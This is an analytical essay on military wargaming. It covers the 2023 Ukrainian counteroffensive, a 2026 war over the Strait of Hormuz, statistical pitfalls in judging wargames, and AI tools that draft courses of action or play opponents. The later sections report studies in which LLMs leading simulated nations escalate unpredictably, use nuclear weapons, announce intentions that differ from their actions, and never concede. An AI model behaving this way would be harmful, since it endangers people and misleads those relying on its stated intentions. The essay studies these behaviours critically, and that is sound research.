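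*Miscalculations, divisions marked offensive planning by U.S., Ukraine* (The Washington Post, 2023) reports that General Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Oleksandr Syrsky, who commanded Ukraine's ground forces, attended several of the games and received briefings on the results. In February Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, asked whether Ukraine could break through such heavily fortified lines. Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin told him that Ukraine would have to fight differently.

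The Americans wanted one massed attack in the south, starting in mid-April. Ukraine instead attacked in June along three axes, two in the south and one around Bakhmut in the east. Its commanders feared that if they committed too many troops at one point, Russia would take ground elsewhere. About half of their brigades were in the north and east.

The Washington Post's *In Ukraine, a war of incremental gains as counteroffensive stalls* describes what followed. On 7 June the 47th Brigade, newly formed and equipped with American Bradley fighting vehicles, set out to advance nearly nine miles in 24 hours and reach the village of Robotyne. About 70% of its soldiers had never been in combat. They had expected fewer mines than they found. A captured Russian map listed more than 20,000 in an area about four miles by four. Missiles hit the leading vehicles, other vehicles drove off the cleared lane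 onto mines, and helicopters and drones attacked those stuck behind them. On the fourth day General Valery Zaluzhny, Ukraine's top commander, stopped the massed assaults and sent men forward on foot in groups of about ten. They took Robotyne on 28 August. In nearly six months Ukraine advanced about 12 miles and never got close to the sea.

American officers blamed the way Ukraine had fought. They said it had spread its forces and started late, which gave Russia time to dig in. It had relied on drone pictures, which don't show buried mines, instead of sending scouts on the ground, and had used too little smoke and mine-clearing equipment. Ukrainian officials answered that no Western army would attempt such an attack without control of the air. Some of the promised vehicles had arrived late or unfit for combat, and 60% of the mine-clearing equipment was damaged or destroyed in the first days.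 Above all, they said, the Americans did not understand how drones had changed the battlefield. A senior Ukrainian military official told the *Post* that wargaming "doesn't work".

Wargamers objected to that conclusion. Halstead, citing a reply by the wargamer Rex Brynen, reports that critics had not considered the context of the games, above all that Ukraine did not adopt the plan the games had produced. The objection is fair, because if a staff games a single massed thrust in April and the army attacks on three axes in June, the attack's result doesn't show whether the thrust would have worked. If nobody gamed the three-axis version, Ukraine also skipped a step that the American headquarters in Baghdad took in 2010, when it held an extra game after its general had chosen a plan.

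The reply doesn't settle the Ukrainian complaint, though. Both versions of the plan needed freshly trained brigades to get through deep minefields without air support, and the 47th's first four days are direct evidence of whether they could. Soldiers in the brigade said that their American trainers had at first refused to let them train with drones because the programme was already fixed. If the games relied on the same picture of the battlefield as the training, playing eight of them would not have corrected it. Settling the matter would require comparing the games' estimates of the hours needed and vehicles lost at the first minefield with what happened to the 47th, but those estimates are not public.

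The advance to the Sea of Azov in the games was the hopeful case, and it came with terrible losses. Euromaidan Press' *Why Ukraine's counteroffensive failed* (2023), like most accounts, contrasts that advance with the 20 km actually gained. Western officials heard about both the risk and the losses but still favoured the attack, partly because they expected a long war of attrition to kill more Ukrainians in the end. That argument may have been wrong, but it gave them a reason to accept a bad risk without misreading the games.

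### The Strait of Hormuz, 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and called for the fall of its government. Within days Iran had halted shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil had passed.

American officials had gamed such a war for years. In an account Business Standard carried in June, participants say they repeatedly concluded that Iran would answer a major American attack by closing the strait. Dennis Ross, a senior official in the Obama White House, said the players looked at the strait first "every single time". Goldenberg (2026), in *I Wargamed Iran for Obama. This Is the Worst-Case Scenario*, draws on 15 years of such games, in which Iran usually held back while the fighting stayed limited. But once the United States joined directly and the regime feared for its survival,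 Iran struck American bases, shipping and oil installations to make the war too damaging to continue.

Many games ended the same way, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the closure seems to have been an assumption in some of them as well as a result. Ross also said, "We assumed that if you go to war with Iran, this was their counterpoint." Iran itself gave better evidence. It had threatened for years to close the strait, and in mid-February its Revolutionary Guards held a live-fire exercise there under the name "Smart Control of the Strait of Hormuz".

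President Trump seems to have heard the warning. Mint reported two weeks into the war that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had told him in several briefings that Iran might close the strait. Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026), relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, says that Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, gave him a similar warning days before the attack. She added that Iran would probably strike American forces and allies across the region, and that killing Khamenei could bring a harder-line government to power. Both reports rely on unnamed people, some of whom may want it known that they or their superiors had spoken up. Trump seemed to say in March that nobody had told him Iran might attack the Gulf states. But John Bolton, his national security adviser in his first term, says the strait was already central to their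 discussions of Iran during that term. Bolton had been arguing for a war to change the regime, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its dangers.

According to Mint's sources, Trump acknowledged the risk but told his team that Tehran would probably capitulate before closing the strait, and that the American military could handle it if Iran tried. There was some basis for this. Iran had backed down in 2011 after President Obama secretly threatened a severe response, and it had left the strait open in June 2025 when American aircraft bombed its nuclear sites. American commandos had captured the president of Venezuela in January. Israel's prime minister assured Trump that the Iranian government could be toppled, and Caine was confident that American forces could cripple Iran's navy and missile arsenal.

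In 2011 and 2025 Iran's leaders could expect to survive if they showed restraint, but the 2026 attack began by killing the supreme leader, so the precedents were a poor guide. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst who has run several simulated wars with Iran, thinks the strait closed because of the attempt at regime change. Goldenberg's condition fits this well. But an official who read only "Iran may close the strait" in a short briefing would not see that condition and, remembering June 2025, could reasonably think the warning had already proved false.

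The games themselves were weak on how Iran would close the strait. Most analysts, and the Pentagon's planners, expected it to use mines, but it relied mainly on missiles and cheap drones. A former senior official said that games under President Biden had not given drones such a large part, even though the Houthis had been using them against ships in the Red Sea since late 2023. Mint's sources, however, say Caine named mines, drones and missiles. He may have listed all three while the detailed planning still concentrated on mines. At a Senate hearing in June 2025, Admiral Brad Cooper, soon to head Central Command, spoke of mine warfare and minesweeping and did not mention drones.

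The way Iran closed the strait undermined one of the main arguments for going ahead. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said in June 2025 that closing the strait would be "economic suicide" for Iran. He would have had a point if Iran had used mines, because a minefield stops Iranian tankers along with everyone else's. But Iran used drones, whose crews can choose their targets. Ships with Iranian oil kept sailing for weeks while others stayed in port, until the United States began to blockade Iranian shipping in April. The players had correctly predicted that Iran would close the strait, but they expected it to use mines, which made their warning easier to dismiss.

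The White House says it was prepared. Its press secretary said the Pentagon had spent decades planning for a closure of the strait and that the operation was meant to take away Iran's ability to close it. Another spokeswoman pointed to the destruction of more than 40 mine-laying vessels, which may be one reason Iran used fewer mines than expected. Before Trump approved the attack, he and his advisers also discussed forcing the strait open and escorting tankers through it.

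Reopening the strait went much worse. Trump promised naval escorts on 3 March, but the Pentagon worried that the warships would be targets until it had destroyed Iran's coastal missiles and drones. Rubio had predicted that the whole world would turn against Iran, yet no ally from outside the region volunteered. In May Trump announced an operation to rescue stranded tankers, but dropped it after a day because Saudi Arabia objected. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, said after a classified briefing in March that the administration had no plan for the strait. It evidently had a plan for mines, but not one that would still work if the regime survived and the allies didn't help.

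Only a small group prepared the war, including the vice president, Rubio and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Officials said this allowed quick decisions and prevented leaks. Some diplomats who handle the Middle East learned from the news that the bombing had begun. The president already knew that the strait might close, but these diplomats might have told him how likely the allies were to help.

Trump had said the war would be over within six weeks. By late August about 3,000 Iranians and 18 American service members had been killed, according to Ynet. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports that the two governments signed a memorandum in June aimed at ending the war, but that by late November talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes. In CBS News' *Live Updates* on 4 December, Iran's top security official says the strait will stay closed until the United States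 meets seven conditions. Trump says he no longer needs a deal because the blockade is working.

The two sides do not agree on whether the strait is closed. International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone* cites a tracking service that counted 5.4 crossings a day in late November, against 84.8 before the war. Central Command says that more than 4,000 ships have crossed under its protection in "recent months". Trackers miss ships that sail with their transponders off, so both figures could be accurate. But even if "recent months" means only three, 4,000 ships is about 44 a day, roughly half the pre-war traffic. Iran now claims to be hitting tankers with mines, but no shipping authority has confirmed this.

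### Telling the four failures apart

A single operation can involve several of these failures at once, so classifying findings and assumptions is more useful than classifying whole wars.

| Failure | What the records would show | Likely example | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tested the plan | No game of the version that the leader adopted | Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, as far as outsiders can tell | A game after the choice, against an enemy free to resist |
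| The test contained a wrong assumption | An input that events contradicted | Mines as Iran's main weapon in the strait | Playing the same attack with other weapons |
| The finding never arrived | Decision-makers or their staffs who did not know of it | Desert Crossing's work on governing Iraq | A department with the duty to turn it into a plan |
| Leaders heard the finding and outweighed it | Briefings, and reasons for going ahead | The closure of the strait | A written reason, and a plan for the case in which it is wrong |

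The distinction matters because a remedy for one failure may do nothing to fix another. More games would not have given Trump new information about whether Iran might close the strait, and a franker briefing would not have added drones to a game whose designers had not thought of them.

Each one also requires different evidence. A declassified report can show what a game assumed, but not who read the report. For that, researchers need briefing notes or testimony, and testimony given after a disaster is less reliable because people usually remember having been worried. This is why Desert Crossing remains hard to classify even though its report has been public since 2006.

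Leaders can be right to act against a wargame's finding. A game can show that an attack will probably close a shipping lane, but elected leaders have to judge how much lost oil is worth accepting to stop a nuclear programme. Their staff can reasonably ask them to say what outweighed the finding. In 2026 the reported reasons were that Tehran would give in first and that the military could cope. Both are planning assumptions, like the brigade's belief that its road will carry tanks, and a wargame could have tested them. A red cell could have played an Iranian leadership that survived the first week and did not give in, and the American players would then have had to reopen the strait with the ships and allies they really had.

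### Why the outcome is a poor judge of the test

One outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast made in odds was sound. In 2023, American intelligence gave Ukraine's offensive an even chance of success. Suppose that beforehand a reader thought two views equally likely: either the estimate was sound and the true chance was 50%, or the planners had badly misjudged the battlefield and it was 10%. Failure had a 50% chance on the first view and a 90% chance on the second, so when the offensive failed, he should have raised his probability for the second view from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%. That is a much smaller change than the headlines about failed wargames implied. This calculation assumes that Ukraine carried out the attack the planners had in mind, which it didn't. The 47th Brigade's experience in the minefield is more informative because it bears on a particular assumption.

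Good outcomes mislead in the same way. A bad plan can succeed because the enemy blunders, and afterwards nobody reviews the game.

Another problem is that people can praise or mock wargaming by choosing which games to cite. In the weeks before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Marine Corps University held a four-day game of the coming war. Its organisers, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, called the game "remarkably prescient" and said it accurately predicted almost all of Russia's major movements in the first week. Gentile and colleagues found that RAND's games, by contrast, had made Russian forces look far more capable than they proved to be in Ukraine. The Marines' game may well have been excellent. But if 20 groups each play a coming war, and each has a 10% chance of getting the first week right by luck, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them will (1 − 0.9²⁰), and people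 will remember that game.

Ignored warnings have the same problem. Imagine 100 military operations, of which 20 fail. Wargaming had produced a warning of disaster before 80 of the 100, but the warnings were worthless because they came equally often before successes and failures. A historian who studies only the 20 failures will find that leaders ignored a warning in 16 of them, and will probably blame the leaders. He would have to study the successes as well to learn that 64 of them also went ahead despite the same kind of warning.

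Every case in this section became famous because of how the operation went, so the cases can show how a finding gets lost or outweighed, but not how often wargames are right or how often leaders are wrong to overrule them. To measure how often, someone would have to take all the games a headquarters played over several years, record what each one found and under what conditions, and only then look at what happened. The conditions would need to be written down precisely beforehand. If the Hormuz games had found only that Iran would close the strait after "a major American attack", people would count June 2025 as either a false alarm or an attack too small to qualify, depending on what they already thought of the games.

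## AI systems that draft and compare courses of action

Large American commands rarely have time to wargame a plan more than once, and often only one of the courses of action (COAs) presented to the commander is a serious option. Defence laboratories and software companies hope to ease both problems with programs that draft and rank COAs. In one American experiment, such programs took less than a minute to do work that took people about 19 minutes.

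### From the order to a ranked list

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes how software could support every stage of planning, from reading the order to recommending a course of action. Park is a lieutenant colonel in South Korea's defence ministry, and Kim works for the country's defence research agency. The paper proposes a design but reports no tests of it, so it doesn't show how well the system would work.

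The staff first enters the order from higher headquarters, which follows a fixed format with sections on the situation, mission, execution, supply, and command and communications. A large language model (LLM) picks out the tasks stated in the order and infers unstated ones. For example, if the order is to take a town, the unstated tasks might be to bridge a river and open the road beyond it. Park and colleagues want this stage to be the most precise, because misreading the mission makes flawed courses of action much more likely.

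Next the system gathers information about the terrain and the enemy. Programs extract rivers, roads, high ground and obstacles from digital maps, overlay them, and add figures for rain, temperature and wind. Other models process drone video, radio messages and written reports.

The system uses a model trained on enemy doctrine, which starts from a template of how the enemy's units normally deploy. The model adjusts their positions to fit the terrain, placing command posts on high ground along the main line of attack and artillery behind hills. When drones or scouts have found some of the real units, it estimates where the rest are. The map shows sighted units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines.

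That distinction can easily get lost later. Suppose the map has three estimated units, and each estimate has a 70% chance of being right. If the estimates are independent, all three are right only 34% of the time (0.7³). A simulation that uses only this map leaves out the 66% of cases in which at least one estimate is wrong, so the staff would need to run each course of action on several versions of the map.

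The system generates candidates by combining the available routes, the enemy's positions and the brigade's own units. In a smaller example from Park and colleagues, a battalion must secure a hill and a road. Ridges across its path favour the defender, and two enemy companies and a platoon hold the front. Park and colleagues believe current AI can generate "all possible CoA options" from such data. At best, it can generate all combinations of the listed routes and units. These won't include a trick that makes the enemy leave the hill unless somebody has added deception to the list.

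A simulation then plays each candidate against the enemy's most likely COA, and the system compares the results by probability of success, expected losses and reliability. For this step, Park and colleagues want to replace today's rule-based simulations with an AI model trained on historical battles, doctrine and the COAs that officers chose as best. Such a model would probably favour plans that resemble those officers already approve of. The comparison also leaves out the enemy's most dangerous COA, although American doctrine requires staffs to play it. At the river, the system might test each plan against an enemy reserve that stays where it is, but not against one that drives for the bridge.

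The commander, who still makes the decision, sees a recommended course of action with its scores, the reasons for them, the phases in which it gains or loses an advantage, and any parts that may need changing. Park and colleagues reject a single model that turns raw data directly into a plan, because officers could not trace how it reached its answer.

Even with those explanations, a planning assumption could go unstated. In the human version of the crossing, an officer wrote down the assumption that the road beyond the river would carry tanks after rain. In the automated version, the road may be a line on a map layer with a speed attached, so nobody has to record that assumption. The commander might ask why a COA scored well and learn that its route is short, but not that it depends on dry ground.

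### COA-GPT

Two years earlier, Goecks and Waytowich (*COA-GPT*, 2024) built and tested a much smaller system at the US Army Research Laboratory. It ran on OpenAI's LLM GPT-4 Turbo, which they did not retrain. Instead, they put everything the model needed for the task into its prompt, the text that a user sends with a request.

The prompt described the mission, gave the coordinates of four bridges, and listed the type and position of every unit on both sides. The doctrine consisted of three short notes that named the forms of manoeuvre and the main kinds of attack and defence. The model could command a unit either to move to a point and fight anything on the way or to attack a particular enemy unit. It returned a name for the course of action, a summary and one command for each unit. A program drew the result on a map, a person typed comments, and the model revised the course of action. After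 the person approved it, the program simulated it several times and reported the scores.

Goecks and Waytowich ran their test in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy video game. A force of 16 units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. It earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit it destroyed, and lost 10 points for each unit that retreated across a bridge or died.

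This rule can give the same score to battles that a commander would hardly call equal. If all 16 units cross and destroy all 17 enemies but lose 10 of their own, the score is 160 + 170 − 100 = 230. If 14 units cross, destroy 10 enemies and lose one of their own, the score is 140 + 100 − 10 = 230. The listed rules also award no points for seizing the objective.

For each version of the system, Goecks and Waytowich generated five COAs and simulated each one ten times. The game involves little randomness, so these 50 runs are closer to five independent results than to 50. Without human comments, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier AI systems that learned the scenario by trial and error. The best of those needed 112,000 simulated battles, whereas COA-GPT produced a plan in seconds. Human comments raised its average score, and the best version scored 3.4% lower than a human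 expert.

The two comments made up much of a plan. The first was to attack the enemy's aviation unit with both friendly aviation units. The second was to send only the scouts to one of the bridges and split the remaining ground force into two groups to attack the enemy's artillery. Goecks and Waytowich had chosen both comments in advance, so part of the improvement came from their own tactical ideas.

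COA-GPT also lost more of its own units than the other systems did, while the human expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this may be because COA-GPT gave each unit a single order at the start, whereas the expert and the other systems controlled their units throughout the battle. That is plausible, and a real commander would also correct his units as they fought, but he would face a harder enemy. The game's standard program sent the enemy's ground units to fixed positions at the main crossings, where they fired at anything in range, and its aviation unit flew a fixed patrol. The model was also given the exact starting position of every enemy unit.

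A current LLM would probably write much better plans than GPT-4 Turbo did, so the 3.4% gap doesn't show what AI can do now. But repeating the test with a better model would not show how its plans fare against an opponent who adapts. Goecks and Waytowich want future simulations to include such an opponent.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force tested AI planning tools with military personnel in three Las Vegas experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Companies and an Air Force software team built the tools in a week or two. The participants were mostly air battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight.

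Henley's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025) is the Air Force's own account of the first experiment. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the second, and Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* describes the third.

| | DASH 1, April 2025 | DASH 2, July 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
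|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Judge which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Match weapons to targets | Draft COAs |
| Time with software | One-seventh of the time people needed alone | Under 10 seconds | Under a minute; people took about 19 minutes |
| Number of options | Three times as many valid ones | 30 times as many | More than people produced |
| Quality | Errors on par with people's | Accuracy on par with people's | Best tool 97% viable; people 48% |

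In the first experiment, battle managers worked through a scenario without the software and then through similar ones with it. Practice may explain part of the sevenfold gain, but it could hardly explain all of it.

Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team behind the experiments, told reporters that in the second experiment the software produced 10 COAs in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes. That makes the software 400 times faster per COA (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). But Claude said the COAs "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, he said, the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud (The War Zone, *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*).

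These figures don't fit the official ones well. Ten COAs is about three times as many as three, not 30 times. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, has put the speed gain at 16 times, according to *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026). The two officers may have been measuring different things, such as the program's speed alone and the speed of a person using it. They may also have defined a COA differently, since the official account says that the second experiment only matched weapons to targets and left COAs to the third.

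The official and press accounts of quality can both be right, because software that is as accurate as people still makes many mistakes if the people do. The Department of War said that in one case 70% of the recommendations were valid, and that a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%.

The third experiment produced the most striking comparison, 97% against 48%. Ohlund explained its limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled navy ship, and only an hour to solve them. Most participants had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. People and software both received about 20 pages of documents and data beforehand, but the people often forgot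 or misremembered them under pressure. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data so its software could use them. None of the companies' six tools was ready for operational use, and drafting COAs is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan.

The comparison is also between the best tool and people in general. Some tool will come first even if all are equally good. If seven tools each got 80% of their COAs right in the long run, and judges looked at 20 COAs from each, the top score would average about 91%. Luck can't explain a gap of 49 points between the best tool and the people, but that tool would probably score somewhat below 97% the next time.

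The organisers saw no hallucinations, which are false outputs that an AI system presents as fact. The tools worked from a defined set of data, which makes hallucinations less likely. But people added the weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed, and weather was the kind of detail the software had missed in the second experiment.

Neither account of the third experiment defines "viable and tactically valid". If the phrase means only that the aircraft have enough fuel and the weapons suit the targets, a COA could pass and still lose to an enemy who does something the software did not predict.

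In May 2026, the Air Force combined tools from the DASH events in a larger experiment called MASH (Edwards, 2026, *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*). Ohlund again reported much faster decisions, but he said the analysis was still under way (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*).

The Pentagon also wants AI tools for planning whole campaigns. In March 2025, its Defense Innovation Unit awarded the company Scale AI a contract for Thunderforge, a project to build planning tools, initially for the American commands in the Pacific and Europe. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 includes Agent Network, a project on AI agents (programs that carry out several steps of work on their own) for tasks from campaign planning to strikes. A campaign can last for months and depends heavily on what the enemy's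 leaders decide, so the 97% figure from an hour's work in Las Vegas doesn't show how good such plans would be.

### What a staff could gain

The most obvious benefit of a tool that drafts a course of action (COA) in a minute is that staffs could compare COAs that really differ. In 2010 the headquarters in Baghdad kept two very similar COAs because it seemed too late to start again. With such a tool, there would almost always be time to write a new one. Officers might also find it easier to drop a draft that nobody had spent a week writing.

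A staff could also test a plan against more possible enemy responses. A computer that simulates one pairing a minute could play ten COAs against ten responses in 100 minutes, far less time than a staff needs to play six pairings by hand. The results might show that the favourite COA beats nine of the responses but fails badly against the tenth, in which the enemy's reserve sets off an hour early. A single game against the most likely response would not reveal this.

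Software is also better at keeping track of detail. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund says, and many faults in a plan come from forgotten details, such as the range of a missile or the fuel an aircraft needs to get home. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third experiment as a sceptic, found that some of the drafts were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. If the software handled the arithmetic, officers could have more time to debate whether the enemy would really wait 20 km from the river.

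All three benefits depend on the software generating options that differ from one another and ranking them soundly, and on the staff having time to check them.

### Winning in the simulator

A simulation's estimate of a COA's chance of success is always somewhat wrong, so choosing the COA with the highest estimate tends to select one whose chance the simulation overestimates. Suppose every COA really has a 50% chance of success and the estimates vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, the highest estimate among three COAs will be 58%, and the highest among 100 will be 75%, even though the COAs with those estimates still have only a 50% chance.

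As with repeated wargames, rerunning the simulation doesn't help if it misrepresents the world. Suppose it treats the road beyond the river as firm when rain has turned it to mud. A staff with three COAs might not send tanks down that road. Among 300 COAs, some will probably use it, and they will rank high because the tanks appear to arrive early. A wider search is therefore more likely to find both good plans and plans that only look good because of the simulator's mistakes.

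The ranking is still useful when scores are far apart. If the typical error is 10 points, a COA that scores 30% is very probably worse than one that scores 80%. A staff can reasonably use the scores to discard the weakest COAs, but it should not use them to choose between COAs that score 78% and 80%.

### Three hundred versions of one plan

In the second DASH experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or some 300 per problem. Those 300 may be variations on far fewer ideas. At the river, a program could produce 300 COAs by combining four crossing sites, five starting times and 15 ways of dividing the companies. If all of them send the tanks over a bridge and down the same road, a single muddy stretch of that road would defeat them all. One COA that took the town by helicopter would add more to the list than most of the 300.

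The number of COAs is therefore a poor measure of their variety. A staff would learn more by asking how many of them would still work if a given assumption failed. In the COA-GPT prompt, Goecks and Waytowich instructed the model to explain how each COA differed significantly from the others, as Army doctrine requires. In the tests, however, they asked for one COA at a time, so the model had no others to compare it with.

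Variation can also be accidental. For *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft Copilot, which then also ran on GPT-4 Turbo, about military uses of LLMs. When they repeated a conversation on another day, some of the answers changed for no apparent reason. If a staff repeats a request and gets a different plan, the change does not necessarily reflect new information.

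The enemy's responses may have the same lack of variety. Park and colleagues suggest training one AI model on enemy doctrine as well, then using it to generate both sides' COAs. If that model never produces a night crossing in boats for the brigade, it may not produce one for the enemy either. This would be a correlated error, a mistake that two checks share, and playing 100 pairings would not reveal it.

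Software makes this problem quicker to fix. An officer who notices that every COA uses the road can ask for one that avoids it and have a draft a minute later. But he has to notice the pattern first, and he may assume from 300 neatly formatted COAs that the search was thorough.

### Drafting faster than people can check

According to Major General Claude's figures, people draft three courses of action (COAs) in 16 minutes, and the software drafts ten in eight seconds. If an officer needs three minutes to check each COA, drafting and checking take 25 minutes for the three written by people and just over half an hour for the software's ten. Checking 300 would take 15 hours. An officer who checks only the three COAs that the software ranks highest finishes in about nine minutes, but he relies on the software to have ranked the sound ones first.

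How much checking matters depends on how good the drafts are. The next table is based on shares of unsound COAs from the DASH experiments and on the assumption that a checker passes every sound COA and catches four out of five unsound ones.

| Who or what drafted the COAs | Unsound before checking | Unsound among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| People, DASH 3 | 52% | 18% |
| Best tool, DASH 3 | 3% | 0.6% |
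| The 70% case, DASH 2 | 30% | 8% |

If the best tool did as well in a real headquarters, its unchecked drafts would be safer than people's checked ones, which is a serious argument for using it. But software may make mistakes that are harder to spot, and Breaking Defense describes those in the second experiment as subtle. If the checker catches only one in five of them, 26% of the COAs that pass in the last row are unsound, compared with 18% of people's. The checkers would also probably be officers like those in the third experiment, whose own COAs were viable less than half the time, and they would be working under the same pressure.

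Officers also might not spend the saved time thinking. The Air Force says the purpose of the experiments is to decide faster than an adversary. Ohlund welcomed the thousands of options in the second experiment because they would let commanders carry out several strikes at once. A headquarters that wants to decide faster will probably shorten its deadlines when drafting gets faster, leaving officers no more time than before to ask whether the road will hold.

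Drafting a plan by hand also teaches the staff how the plan works. In the river example, officers who worked backwards from the enemy's arrival know why the commander must order the air strike by hour 4, and what to do if the drone reports the enemy's column half an hour late. Officers who receive the same matrix from a program can read the deadline, but they may have to work out the reason for it while the column is approaching.

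## AI systems as opponents and umpires in wargames

A drafting tool can produce a course of action (COA) in a minute, but somebody still has to play the enemy against it. On most staffs, an intelligence officer does this alongside other work. An LLM can play the enemy instead, and it can also umpire the game and write the report. At the river crossing, an LLM could command the enemy's tank reserve, rule on how long the air strike delays it, and write the report for the commander.

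| Job | What the model receives | What it returns | What an error does to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing the enemy | Its forces and aims, the rules, what it can see of the other side | Orders for each turn, often with reasons | A fault in the plan stays hidden, or the enemy does something no real one would |
| Umpiring | Both sides' moves, the state of the game, perhaps a rulebook | A result, such as losses or hours of delay | A ruling creates or removes a fault, and every later turn starts from it |
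| Writing up | The log of the game, the scenario, figures on losses and hits | A report with findings and advice | The commander reads about a game that did not happen |

Officers around the map can see when an enemy reserve sits idle for no reason. A bad ruling is harder to spot because it comes with a plausible explanation. A bad report is the hardest for the commander to catch because it may be all he sees.

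### The studies of 2024

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight copies of the same LLM each run a fictional nation. Over 14 simulated days, each copy chose from 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to a nuclear attack. Games began from a quiet world, an invasion or a cyberattack. The five models tested were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a raw version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, often through arms races, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons. The raw version of GPT-4 was the most violent, but a headquarters would be unlikely to use it.

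Those games had no human players for comparison. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, ran a wargame of a fictional crisis between the United States and China with 214 national security experts, then had LLMs simulate the decisions of similar teams. People and models broadly agreed, but according to Payne's (2026) summary in *AI Arms and Influence*, the models were significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. The models also made much the same choices whether the prompt described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. This last finding matters most for testing a plan, because whoever plays the enemy has to act as that particular enemy would.

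Newer models have replaced all of these, so the results are historical. A staff buying an AI opponent today can still ask the vendor, as Lamparth and colleagues asked, whether the AI plays differently when it is assigned a different character.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London used three later models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have successors. In each of 21 games, two models led rival nuclear powers. One power had better technology, and the other had a larger conventional army and a leader who liked taking risks. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once.

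Every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing an action with a more violent one, and only the side that had taken the action knew it was an accident.

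| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

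Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of its game against itself, so 7% is a single game. Only Gemini chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated its chosen actions, which were already a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign.

Of the models, GPT-5.2 changed most when a game had a deadline. On Payne's scale, where all-out nuclear war is 1,000, the median of its highest action in a game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. In two games, GPT-5.2 destroyed Gemini just after Gemini had cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint in its forecast. Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. Staffs should still be careful, because a COA wargame always has a last turn. If told which turn that is, an AI playing the enemy may gamble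 late only because the game is about to end.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models to choose, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

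The game's instructions and scoring may also be part of the reason. *Age of LLM* (2026) describes a contest in which two models fight over a map. The instructions name nuclear and military victory in the first sentence and mention peace only as a way to force a draw. The game's designers think this may have contributed to the lopsided results. A win earns three points, a draw one, and defeat or mutual destruction none, so a player who cares only about points and is sure to lose has no reason to avoid mutual destruction. Every one of Payne's games ended with a winner too, so his models may have had little to gain by conceding. Similarly, if an enemy in a COA wargame never withdraws, the wording of the prompt could be the cause.

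The results of a wargame also depend on which model is used. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, put GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, all since replaced, in charge of nations in 90 simulated crises. Llama chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini. If a staff tested its plan for protecting a city against only one of these models, the result would reflect that model's tendencies as much as the quality of the plan.

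### Models against human players

A model can beat another model and still play badly. *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people. The team, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, took its questions from more than 400,000 recorded games on a Chinese wargaming platform. About 150 people answered them, from beginners to national-level players and military instructors. The table gives scores out of 100.

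| Task | Questions | Groups of people | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
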